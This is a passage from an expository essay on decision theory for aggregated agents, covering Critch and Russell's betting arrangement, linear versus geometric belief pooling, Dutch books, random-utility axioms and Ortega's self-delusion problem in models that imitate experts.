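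Before the robot sees the cake, Alice and Bob both expect to gain influence. Alice thinks her weight will rise to 0.9 with probability 0.9 and fall to 0.1 otherwise, so she expects a weight of 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself. They can't both be right, and over a long series of observations the policy gives increasing priority to the party whose beliefs predict them better. Critch and Russell note that both parties must remain willing to honor the arrangement after the bets have been settled. Bob has a strong reason to reopen the deal once he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, since otherwise each would learn something from the other's willingness to bet. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a later version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*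 and implemented a simple agent that follows it.

### A utility function with a fictional variable

In the combined problem, the robot maximizes the expected value of a utility function that depends on both who gets the cake and how the coin landed. It has no utility function over the division of the cake alone. Before seeing the color, it values a guaranteed split at 20 and a guaranteed gift of the whole cake to either person at 15, but it prefers a policy that always gives one of them the whole cake. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the color. Adding it to the description of the outcome, so that the robot likes Alice to have red cake and Bob to have green, would therefore be the same move as treating Monday's apples and Wednesday's apples as different goods.

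The utility mixture therefore fails the first of the three standards from the first section. It meets the second because its utility function depends on one definite hidden variable. The coin lands once and its result doesn't change, so the mixture is also safe from a sure loss.

Critch calls the hidden variable "merely a fiction". It implies that if the world works as Alice thinks, then Alice's utility is the right one to maximize, and the same for Bob. Nothing in the story supports that link, since Alice can be right about the color of cakes without deserving more of them. Critch suggests, though, that a person who acted on such a mixture of outlooks might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

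In other cases the color of a cake really is evidence about whom to serve. Suppose a robot ought to serve the owner of the house it is in, but doesn't know whether that house is Alice's, where nine cakes in ten are red, or Bob's, where nine in ten are green. Giving a red cake to Alice is then good inference, even though the calculation is the same as before.

If the robot is unsure about both the facts and the goal but sees no link between them, it should consider four combinations of beliefs and utilities instead of two. The bet is worth 27 when the beliefs and utilities come from the same person and 3 when one comes from Alice and the other from Bob. With equal weights, the average is 15, so the robot should split the cake. Treating beliefs and utilities as independent is the same as averaging them separately. In the duel, the two same-person combinations are worth 0.1 each and the two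 mixed ones −4.1 each, so the average is −2, as before.

### Spurious unanimity

Both duelists want to fight only because each thinks the other will die. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) uses the term spurious unanimity for cases like this, where people prefer the same option for different reasons. He argues that a group has no obligation to respect such unanimity. Someone who decides for the group needs a reason to rank one option above another, and the fact that everyone prefers it isn't one, since people can merely share a taste. The reason has to come from the members' own reasons, and the decision-maker can't accept all of these when they contradict each other. Mongin's objection doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, since each duelist can defend his preference.

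This objection applies to the cake too. Whatever the color, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and sharing produces 40. If the true chance of a red cake is q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob, and these can't both be above 20. At least one of them is making a mistake by agreeing to it.

Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto principle. Their version applies only when the options depend on events to which all members give the same probability, so it doesn't apply to the duel. They prove that a group which maximizes expected utility satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. For such a group, the restricted principle allows only the separate averaging that Hylland and Zeckhauser ruled out. Gilboa and colleagues claim that the group can't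 justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that the duel shouldn't happen.

People can also agree on a probability by accident. Suppose a ring is in one of three drawers. Ann has searched the second drawer and Bob the third, and both found nothing. Each now gives the first drawer a probability of 1/2, so the restricted principle applies to bets on that drawer, and the group has to give it 1/2 as well. But if they shared what they know, they would be certain that the ring is in the first drawer. Pivato and Tchouante raise this objection and call it "complementary ignorance". They also think that one theorem shouldn't fix both the group's beliefs and its values, because beliefs are a question of evidence and values are a question of ethics.

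The unrestricted principle has a practical defense. Critch's parties are deciding whether to build a shared machine, and either can walk away. If the machine's policy leaves out a bet that both want, the deal is less attractive to both. Their unanimity then matters, whatever their reasons, because building the machine requires their consent. This defense works for Alice and Bob, and for two governments negotiating over a joint system, but not for a single system whose components are only hypotheses, which can't walk away. For that system, the deciding question is whether the link between facts and goals is real. If it is, the bet is better under each hypothesis, and the agreement isn't spurious.

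### A Dutch book against fixed weights

The cake example showed that a system with fixed weights can miss a deal that both components want. Such a system can also lose money with certainty. Suppose two components have equal weights and value money in the same way, so that the system's price for a ticket is the average of what the components would pay. Component 1 gives an event E a probability of 0.9 and, if E happens, gives a second event H a probability of 0.8. For component 2, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

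Before anything happens, the system's probability for E is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Its probability for both E and H is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.37, so its probability for H given E is 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74. Posterior weighting gives the same answer after E happens, because the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A system that keeps equal weights gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

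A bookmaker who knows this sells the system three tickets in advance, each at the system's own price. The first costs $37 and pays $100 if E and H both happen. The second costs $37 and pays $74 if E doesn't happen. The third costs $12 and pays $24 if E happens. If E happens, the bookmaker then offers the system $50 for a promise to pay $100 if H happens. The system now gives H a probability of 0.5, so it accepts.

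| | E and H | E, not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the three tickets | −86 | −86 | −86 |
| $100 on E and H | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| $74 on not E | 0 | 0 | +74 |
| $24 on E | +24 | +24 | 0 |
| Price received for the promise | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| Payment on the promise | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−12** | **−12** | **−12** |

Without the side bet, the system would lose $24 if E happened and nothing otherwise. The side bet spreads that loss over both cases. The system is exactly indifferent to each of the four trades at these prices, but the bookmaker could give it a dollar more on each and still make at least $8.

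A system that foresaw the last trade would refuse the first three, but it would still be dynamically inconsistent. By its current judgment, selling the promise for $50 after E would lose it $24 with probability 0.5, so it would pay up to $12 now to prevent anyone from offering it that trade later.

With posterior weights, the system would ask $74 for the promise. It would then gain $12 if E happened and lose $12 if it didn't, which is a fair bet at its own odds. But this protects the system only if the weights depend on how well the components predict the events being bet on. The cautious and bold financial writers, for example, might disagree about whether a bank will fail. If the weights are only meant to identify who wrote the column, the bank's failure doesn't change them, because a poor forecaster is just as likely to have been the author. A utility mixture with those weights lacks the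 protection, just like the system that kept equal weights after E, even though it has applied Bayes' rule correctly to authorship.

### Multiplying beliefs instead of adding them

Fixed weights can be safe if the system multiplies the components' probabilities instead of averaging them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, raises each component's probability for a state to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all states. With two equally weighted components, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities for each state, then rescaling.

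In the Dutch book example there are three states. Component 1 assigns probabilities of 0.72 to E with H, 0.18 to E without H, and 0.1 to no E. Component 2 assigns 0.02, 0.08 and 0.9. The square roots of the products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.3, which rescale to about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56. The pooled probability of H given E is therefore 0.5 before E is observed. After E is observed, the components' probabilities of H are 0.8 and 0.2, and pooling them also gives 0.5. The system's prices are consistent over time, so the bookmaker cannot exploit them.

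Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that this is essentially the only fixed rule for combining current preferences that gives such a result. He requires the group to maximize expected utility, update by Bayes' rule when its members all learn something, respond continuously to its members' preferences, and respect their unanimous indifference when they agree about every probability. Unless there are exactly two states, a group that meets these requirements must add up utilities and pool beliefs geometrically.

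His example is a variant of the duel in which the second man doesn't mind dying, so he assigns 0 to losing. The average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. At first there is some chance that the second man has a superior weapon, but then both men learn that he doesn't. With linear pooling, the group's expected utility for the duel rises from −0.75 to −0.19, so the group still opposes the duel. If the group had instead updated its own earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule, the expected utility would have been about 0.08, and the group would have let the men fight. With geometric pooling, the expected utility rises from −0.74 to 0.01, the same value that Bayes' rule gives.

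Dietrich adds that linear pooling violates Bayes' rule even if its weights can vary with the members' current preferences, unless one member gets all the weight on beliefs. This result doesn't apply to posterior weights, because they depend on each component's record of predicting past events. That record can't be worked out from the components' current beliefs, so the system has to store it.

Geometric pooling also identifies the drawer that holds the ring. Ann gives the three drawers probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and Bob gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Multiplying their probabilities rules out the second and third drawers, so the first gets a probability of 1, whereas the linear average gives it 1/2. *Support for geometric pooling* examines cases like this, in which agents start from the same beliefs, receive private information and announce their conclusions. It finds that, under certain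 assumptions, geometric pooling is equivalent to updating on the announcements by Bayes' rule.

A geometric pool has one probability function and one utility function over ordinary outcomes, so it meets all three standards. But it overrides some agreements that look sound. Suppose one component gives three states probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both give the first state 0.5, but the geometric pool gives it 0.56. The system would pay $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first state occurs, though both components value it at $50. If someone redescribes the last two states as one, both components have beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, and the pool gives the first state 0.5 again. Linear pooling doesn't depend on the description in this way. Dietrich replies that real people's beliefs also shift when someone describes the possibilities more finely, so linear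 pooling isn't stable in practice either.

A robot that uses the geometric pool also turns down the bet on the cake. It gives red and green equal probabilities and values giving the whole cake to either person at 15 and splitting it at 20, so it always splits. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 20 from this robot and 27 from Critch and Russell's.

### Pooling what agents aim for

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same two formulas to agents modeled as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favors the outcomes to which it gives high probability. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of the training text. Adding up the weighted utilities of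 several such agents and converting the total back into probabilities gives the geometric pool.

They then ask when joining a pool benefits every member, meaning that each member has higher expected utility under the pool's distribution than under the member's own. This can happen under geometric pooling, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. It never happens under linear pooling.

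For example, two equally weighted agents might both favor the first of three outcomes. The first agent's probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the second's are 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. The geometric pool is about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. It gives the shared favorite more probability, and each agent's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. The linear pool is 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. Each agent's expected utility falls to −0.81 under this pool, because the agent faces a 10 per cent chance of the outcome it likes least.

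Lee and colleagues show that an agent's gain from joining a linear pool is the entropy of its own distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), minus the pool's entropy, minus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. The pool's entropy is at least the weighted average of its members' entropies, so the weighted average of their gains can't be positive, and if one member gains, another must lose.

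These results depend on treating an agent's predictions as its goals, which is a strong assumption, since an agent can expect rain without wanting it. The geometric pool in this model also isn't an expected-utility maximizer in the usual sense, because it still produces each of the two less favored outcomes 5 per cent of the time. A maximizer that could choose freely would produce the first outcome every time. Lee and colleagues explain the failure of linear pooling by comparing it to random dictatorship, the procedure that a policy mixture follows.

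## One agent drawn at random and kept for a conversation

A policy mixture can draw one component at the start of a conversation and let it make every choice throughout. A language model appears to work differently, because the network calculates probabilities for the next word, the program picks a word, and the network repeats the calculation with the longer text. But if each new word also updates the weights on the components, this procedure can produce the same conversations, with the same probabilities, as drawing one component and keeping it.

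### Drawing once or choosing step by step

Take, as an illustration, a travel assistant with three components.

| Component | Weight | Transport | Lodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel guest | 0.5 | train | hotel |
| Camper | 0.3 | train | campsite |
| Flyer | 0.2 | flight | campsite |

If the assistant draws a component and keeps it, it books the train and a hotel with probability 0.5, the train and a campsite with probability 0.3, and a flight and a campsite with probability 0.2. It never books a flight and a hotel.

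Now suppose the assistant draws no agent in advance and picks each booking from the weighted mixture. It books the train with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The flyer would never have booked the train, so Bayes' rule reduces the flyer's weight to 0 and raises the other two weights to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The assistant then books a hotel with probability 0.625. It therefore books both the train and the hotel with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, as before. The other combinations also keep their probabilities, and the assistant still never books a flight and a hotel.

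The general proof is a cancellation. With two components, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each would take some action first, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities that each would follow it with some other action. (For a maximizer, these are all 1 or 0 unless options tie.) Keeping one draw gives the two actions together a probability of w₁·p₁·q₁ + w₂·p₂·q₂. A system that picks each action from the mixture takes the first with probability w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂. It then updates its weights and takes the second with probability

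(w₁·p₁·q₁ + w₂·p₂·q₂) / (w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂)

Multiplying these two probabilities cancels the denominator, which leaves the formula for one kept draw. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so the result holds for conversations of any length.

This works only if the system treats its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of updating a model that both acts and observes. The first multiplies each component's weight by the probabilities that the component gave to the action and to the observation. The second leaves out the action. Text prediction uses the first, because the network treats its own earlier words like any other text. The paper recommends the second when the model chooses for itself, since the model could otherwise mistake its own choice for evidence about the world. But if the travel assistant left out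 its actions, the hotel guest would still have a weight of 0.5 after the assistant booked a flight, and the assistant would book both a flight and a hotel in 10 per cent of conversations.

The system also needs the whole record of the conversation. If the conversation grows so long that the network can no longer read the train booking, the flyer regains its weight.

### When the components expect different observations

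The proof left out observations because it assumed that the components agree on how likely each observation is. Under that assumption, an observation multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels.

Suppose instead that a forecast of rain arrives after the assistant has booked the train. The hotel guest expected such a forecast with probability 0.6 and the camper with probability 0.2, but neither changes its choice of lodging because of it. With one kept draw, the chance of a hotel is still 0.625, since the weather doesn't affect which component the assistant drew. An assistant that picks from the mixture multiplies 0.625 by 0.6 and 0.375 by 0.2 to get 0.375 and 0.075, so it books a hotel with probability 0.375 / 0.45 = 0.83. The two systems no longer produce the same conversations equally often.

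Even then, every history is one that some single component could have produced. The system takes an action only if some component with a positive weight might take it. That component's weight is positive only if it might also have taken every earlier action, since a single action that it would never take reduces its weight to 0 for good. So at least one component could have produced the history from beginning to end. (This assumes that the remaining components don't all give an observation a probability of 0, because Bayes' rule would then require dividing by 0.)

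### Why one utility function doesn't fit

A kept draw is a coherent agent in each conversation, but that doesn't make the mixture as a whole an expected-utility maximizer. Critch and Russell use a simple formula for a system that chooses a policy at random before it starts and then sticks to it. By any utility function, the value of the random choice is the average of the policies' values, weighted by their probabilities:

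EU(mixture) = w₁·EU(policy 1) + w₂·EU(policy 2) + …

For any utility function, the mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of its components' expected utilities. The mixture therefore maximizes that function only if every component with a positive weight does too.

For a single choice, such a function is easy to find. The cautious component prefers the savings account to the single share and the bold one prefers the share, so a function that gives both options the same utility makes both components' choices optimal. But the function must also work for other choices. If the savings account held $5 more, both components would still choose as before, so the function would still have to give the two options the same utility, which means the extra $5 would add no utility.

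The same argument applies to outcomes other than money. Suppose two components strictly disagree about two lotteries, and we mix a tiny chance of some other outcome into one of them. If the chance is small enough, the components still disagree, so the function must still rank the lotteries equal. That's possible only if the added outcome has the same utility as the lottery we added it to. Since the added outcome could be anything, the function must give every outcome the same utility, which makes it consistent with any behavior.

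The formula also shows when another policy would be better than a kept draw for some component and worse for none. By Critch and Russell's lemma, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the components' expected utilities, though the weights needn't be the posterior weights. A kept draw maximizes such a sum only if each component's favorite policy also maximizes it. In the holiday example, no weights make both the mountains and the beach maximize the sum, because the lake is worth 0.6 to each component. If the lake were worth 0.5, equal weights would give all three holidays the same score, and a coin toss between the mountains and the beach would be Pareto-optimal.

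An agent drawn once and kept for the conversation does better by the two weaker standards. Its choices fit one utility function that depends on a hidden variable, the component drawn. It is also safe from a sure loss within a conversation, because the same component makes every choice.

A system that picks each action from the mixture is also safe from any set of trades that loses money on every possible result, even if the components expect different observations. If a component gives every possible observation some chance, the system might happen to act as that component would from start to finish, whatever it observes. Trades that always lost the system money would therefore always lose money for that component acting alone. This can't happen, because the component accepts only trades that it expects to leave it no worse off.

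### What a small bonus reveals

A system that takes the savings account in 72 per cent of conversations and the share in the rest is not indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would take the savings account every time if it came with an extra $5. The mixture would still take it 72 per cent of the time, because the cautious component already takes it and $5 isn't enough to change the bold one's choice.

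With many components, the bonus may change the choices of a few. Suppose their preferences between two accounts are spread evenly, by weight, from $500 in favor of one to $500 in favor of the other. A $5 bonus changes the choices of components with 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so a 50–50 split becomes 50.5–49.5. If the system were indifferent between the accounts, the bonus would change the split to 100–0.

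The test rules out indifference, but it doesn't show where the randomness comes from. An agent that always prefers the savings account, but presses the wrong button 28 per cent of the time, would also ignore the $5. Repeating the question in the same conversation can distinguish this agent from one drawn at random and kept, because only the agent that presses the wrong button will sometimes change its answer.

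The axiom the mixture violates across conversations depends on how we define preference. If we say the mixture prefers one option to another only when it always chooses that option, completeness fails, because it doesn't prefer either the savings account or the share, and it isn't indifferent between them. If we say it prefers whichever option it chooses more often, completeness holds, but transitivity may fail.

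### The adviser's timetable

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell a story about a doctoral student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. In 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, B over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and C over A 20 times. Jim begins to doubt her rationality.

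She explains that she always picks the place closest to where she has been teaching. She therefore ranks the places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Each of her majorities comes from two of the three days, but her preferences aren't cyclical on any single day.

The same three orders produced a cycle when a utility mixture rescaled utilities separately for each menu, but here the cycle comes from counting choices. Suppose a system has three equally weighted components with these orders, and someone asks it to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A. If all three questions come in one conversation, the answers match one component's order, so they never form a cycle.

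If each question is asked in a new conversation and the system samples its answers, each answer comes from a new draw. The system picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. It gives the reverse cycle with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. The chance of a cycle in either direction is therefore 1/3.

A developer can also make the system give its most likely answer instead of sampling. Each new conversation then amounts to a majority vote among the components, and the three answers always form a cycle.

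### Three trades in three settings

The dean's three trades show what this can cost. Suppose the system manages an account that holds A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each for a $1 fee. The fee is too small to change any component's preferences among A, B and C.

In one conversation, the trader can never complete all three swaps. The component with the order ABC refuses the first one. CAB takes C and stops, since C is its favorite. BCA takes C, swaps it for B, and refuses to give up B. So a component pays at most $2, and only for something it prefers even after the fees.

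If each offer comes in a new conversation and the system samples its answers, it accepts each swap with probability 2/3. It accepts all three with probability 8/27, which leaves it with A again and $3 less. If it instead gives its most likely answer, it accepts all three every time.

| Setting | Answers form a cycle | All three trades go through |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0 | 0 |
| New conversations, sampled answers | 1/3 | 8/27 |
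| New conversations, likeliest answers | 1 | 1 |

The 8/27 figure holds only if the trader gives up after one refusal. A trader who repeats a refused offer in a new conversation needs 4.5 offers on average to complete the three trades, and ten offers are enough with probability 0.997. This is close to a sure loss, but not quite one, because the system might refuse every time.

Foresight doesn't protect the majority from Gustafsson's second money pump, because that pump relies only on comparisons between two contracts at a time, and the majority makes those comparisons the same way the academic did.

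Majority choice satisfies independence, though. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two each component prefers, so each side keeps the same total weight and the majority stays the same. By contrast, a group that prefers to toss a coin for the kidney can have a transitive ranking, but it violates independence.

Majority choice can be intransitive even with only two components. If they have equal weights and disagree about A and B, the vote is tied. Adding $5 to A may leave it tied, although both components prefer A with the $5 to A alone. Majority choice then ranks A with the $5 above A alone, but treats B as equal to both.

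### A limit on how cyclical a mixture can look

A mixture of transitive components can produce cycles across conversations, but only up to a point. Let P(x, y) be the probability that it chooses x over y. Regenwetter and colleagues use a condition called the triangle inequality, which every such mixture must satisfy for any three options:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Suppose components with 90 per cent of the weight prefer x to y, and components with 90 per cent of the weight prefer y to z. Then components with at least 80 per cent of the weight have both preferences and must prefer x to z, so the system must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time.

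Jim considers switching to another student's adviser, who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C 70 per cent of the time. No mixture of transitive orders can produce these choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. For Jim's own adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit, although the other adviser's choices look more sensible because the majorities are transitive.

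The inequality also limits the trader's chance of getting all three swaps accepted. A component with a strict transitive order refuses at least one of the swaps, so the mixture's three acceptance probabilities add up to at most 2. Their product is largest when each is 2/3. If the trader makes each offer once, in a new conversation with a sampled answer, the highest chance that any such mixture accepts all three is therefore 8/27.

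The difference between the two tests matters for research on people. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky asked eight students to choose between five gambles, two at a time, and repeated each pair 20 times. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more often, and concluded that some students had intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority cycle doesn't show this, since the student may have had a transitive preference each time, as Jim's adviser did.

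In a reanalysis of 107 data sets that pooled different people's choices, only 12 violated the conditions for a mixture of strict orders, and only four of those violations were statistically significant. With a 5 per cent threshold, we would expect about five false alarms even if there were no real violations.

For up to five options, when the chooser must always pick one, some mixture of strict orders fits the choice probabilities if they satisfy the triangle inequality. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applies the same condition to 20 language models. But a mixture that fits the probabilities may not have produced the choices. A system that always tosses a fair coin passes, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So does an equal mixture of two components with opposite cycles. Asking all three questions in one conversation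 would distinguish both systems from a mixture of strict orders in which one component is drawn and kept for the conversation. The coin tosser would give a cycle a quarter of the time and the cyclical components would give one every time, but a transitive component never would.

### Axioms for random choice

The triangle inequality depends only on how components rank options. Expected-utility maximizers must also treat risk consistently, which restricts the mixture further. For single choices, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in *Random expected utility* (2006) that a random choice rule is equivalent to drawing a utility function at random and maximizing its expected value if and only if the rule satisfies four conditions.

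*Monotonicity* means that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. If a system that satisfies this condition takes the savings account 72 per cent of the time, adding the index fund can't raise that to 80 per cent. Some human choices violate monotonicity, for instance when adding a slightly worse version of a product makes people more likely to buy the better one.

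*Linearity* is independence applied to choice frequencies. Mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery in the same proportion must leave the frequencies unchanged. In each of Allais's two choices, the other 66 tickets pay the same amount under both options, and the two choices differ only in that amount. If the system takes the certain $2,400 in 80 per cent of conversations, it must also take $2,400 on 34 tickets over $2,500 on 33 in 80 per cent. So a mixture of expected-utility maximizers can't reproduce the common human pattern, whatever the weights.

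*Extremeness* means that the system never chooses an option that is itself a mixture of other options on the menu. Suppose the menu has the savings account, the share and a coin toss between them. The cautious component takes the savings account and the bold one takes the share, so the system never chooses the coin toss, even though its own choices look like the result of one. Diamond's planner, by contrast, wants to toss a coin for the kidney.

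*Mixture continuity* means that when someone gradually changes the proportions in which two menus are mixed, the choice frequencies also change gradually.

These conditions take the place of the four axioms for a single utility function. The mixture doesn't have one utility function, but a probability distribution over utility functions describes its choices. An observer can test for such a distribution without examining the system's internals, but needs choice frequencies from many menus, and each choice has to come from a new conversation.

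### What earlier choices reveal

Within a conversation, the system's earlier choices help predict its later ones. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) extends the theory to this case and uses voting as an example. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 probably has a different chance of voting Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat. The first vote can predict the second without having changed anyone's mind, because it reveals political preferences that tend to last.

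An analyst who ignores this can find violations that aren't there. In another of their examples, parents choose between two elementary schools and then choose after-school care. Parents at both schools can keep the child at home or pay for a private center, and one school also offers a cheap program. At the school with the program, 30 per cent of parents choose the private center, compared with 20 per cent at the other. The center is more popular where there are more options, which looks like a violation of monotonicity but isn't one, because different kinds of parents chose each school. The same can happen when someone compares a language model's answers at the same point in two conversations that began differently.

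Frick and colleagues' axioms limit how much earlier choices can matter. Under one of them, if adding an option doesn't change how often an existing option is chosen, then choosing the existing option must reveal the same thing about the agent with or without the addition.

Suppose the travel assistant can also book a coach, which only the camper prefers to the train. Flights still have a probability of 0.2, so a flight booking still means the flyer was drawn, and the assistant must choose lodging after a flight exactly as before. But the probability of the train falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A train booking now means the hotel guest was drawn, so the probability that a hotel follows rises from 0.625 to 1. If adding the coach changed the assistant's choice of lodging after a flight, the assistant couldn't be a mixture of this kind. This axiom excludes the "mere exposure" effect, in which seeing an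 option and not choosing it changes later choices.

Another axiom deals with choices that nobody gets to observe. Parents at the school with its own program can always choose that program, so their choices don't show what they would do without it. But suppose the school admits applicants by lottery and sends the losers to the other school. If parents maximize expected utility, the chance of winning doesn't affect which of them apply, so the losers have the same mix of preferences as the winners. The losers' choices at the other school therefore show what the winners would have done there. The same method would work on a system that is randomly given either its choice or an alternative.

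Frick and colleagues prove that these two axioms, together with a continuity condition and Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions after every history, exactly characterize an agent whose utility function may change over time in any pattern that its own choices don't affect. A kept draw is the special case in which the utility function never changes, which allows a stronger prediction. If the system once chose the train over the flight, it must choose the train whenever the same choice returns, unless it has learned something relevant or was indifferent.

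Their theory assumes that a past choice reveals a preference without creating one. That distinction is hard to maintain for a travel assistant that picks each action from the mixture, because its earlier booking changes the weights. Editing the record can show whether the assistant works this way or drew a component at the start and stored it. Finished conversations can't show this when the components agree about observations. Suppose the assistant books a flight and someone changes the record to say that it booked the train. An assistant that had stored the flyer would still book a campsite. One that works from the record would give the flyer a weight of 0 and book a hotel with probability 0.625.

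## A new draw at every decision

The travel assistant treated its own bookings as evidence, so it behaved as if one component had been drawn at the start and kept. This was harmless because its components differed only in taste. If the components have different information about the world, a system that treats its own choices as evidence can end up with false beliefs. It can avoid this by updating its weights only on what it observes and drawing a new component from those weights at every decision. However, its actions may then be inconsistent with one another, since different components may choose them.

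### The prize and the frog

In an example by Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert has heard which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A network is trained on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had heard. It learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

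Now the network takes the expert's place. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice the way it treated the expert's choices, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, because only an expert who had heard "box 1" would have opened it. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. The true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

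The network is in effect a mixture of two components, an expert who thinks the prize is in box 1 and an expert who thinks it is in box 2. Let p₁ be the probability that component 1 would take the system's latest action, and r₁ the probability that it gives to what the system observes afterwards, with p₂ and r₂ for component 2. *Conditioning* on the action, as the travel assistant did, gives component 1 a new weight of

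w₁·p₁·r₁ / (w₁·p₁·r₁ + w₂·p₂·r₂)

*Intervening* means leaving out the probability of the action:

w₁·r₁ / (w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂)

When the system picks box 1, p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. Conditioning on that choice therefore gives component 1 a weight of 1 before anyone has looked inside. If a frog then turns up, both products are 0 and the formula is undefined. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves both weights at 0.5 until the contents are visible, and then gives all the weight to the component that was right.

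The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the location caused the choice. When the system picks at random, the location has no influence on the choice, just as if someone outside the system had set it. What happens next is still evidence, because the location does influence that. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, compare the system to a statistician who uses her model of some data to simulate the next value. She can't learn about the world from a number she made up, but if she passes the number on and the world responds, she can learn from the response.

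The right formula depends on what causes what, which the recordings don't show. Suppose someone waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box. The recordings would look the same, but a system that expected the prize to be in whichever box it picked would now be right.

### Levers and padlocks

Ortega and colleagues compare the two formulas on an imaginary slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A system that doesn't know the best lever imitates the expert in three 20-round runs with each formula.

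With conditioning, the system settled on the best lever in one run and on wrong levers in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad lever in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that lever paid out only five times. With intervening, the system tried more levers early on. Over the last five rounds of its three runs, it pulled the best lever 14 times out of 15, compared with 5 out of 15 with conditioning.

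Six short runs are weak evidence, but the formulas show why conditioning went wrong. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one, so under conditioning each pull multiplies the lever's odds relative to any other lever by 6. A payout then triples those odds, and a failure divides them by 3, so a pull that pays nothing still doubles them. Under intervening, a payout triples the odds and a failure divides them by 3, with no added factor for the pull itself.

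More rounds wouldn't reliably correct the mistake. Once a conditioning system is nearly certain of a wrong lever, it pulls that lever six times as often as the best one, and its odds in favor of the wrong lever typically grow by about two-thirds each round.

The system in this demonstration has an exact model of the machine and the expert, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a trained network makes the same mistake. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small network on games in which experts open a padlock by flipping 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches were the same in every game, and those of the last five were random. The experts knew the whole code, so whenever an expert flipped one of the last five switches, it ended up in the right position. The network could only guess those five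 settings, but after guessing it tended to predict that the lock would open.

Douglas and colleagues found that the gap between these predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the network further on its own games, with the failures labeled as failures. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the extra training mostly corrected the network's predictions rather than its play.

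Ortega and colleagues expect the same problem in language models, and give a hypothetical example. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then reads a text that names Maxwell as the author, and because people who write such texts usually know who the author is, the model builds on its own guess. They add that the two formulas give nearly the same results when the observations already reveal the hidden information, as they would if the user had pasted in the title page.

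Ortega and colleagues' own remedy is to let the system act during training and have an expert say, at each point it reaches, what the expert would have done there. This teaches the system to intervene, but an expert must be available to answer. They say that learning the same thing from recordings alone is an open problem.

### Two steps that have to match

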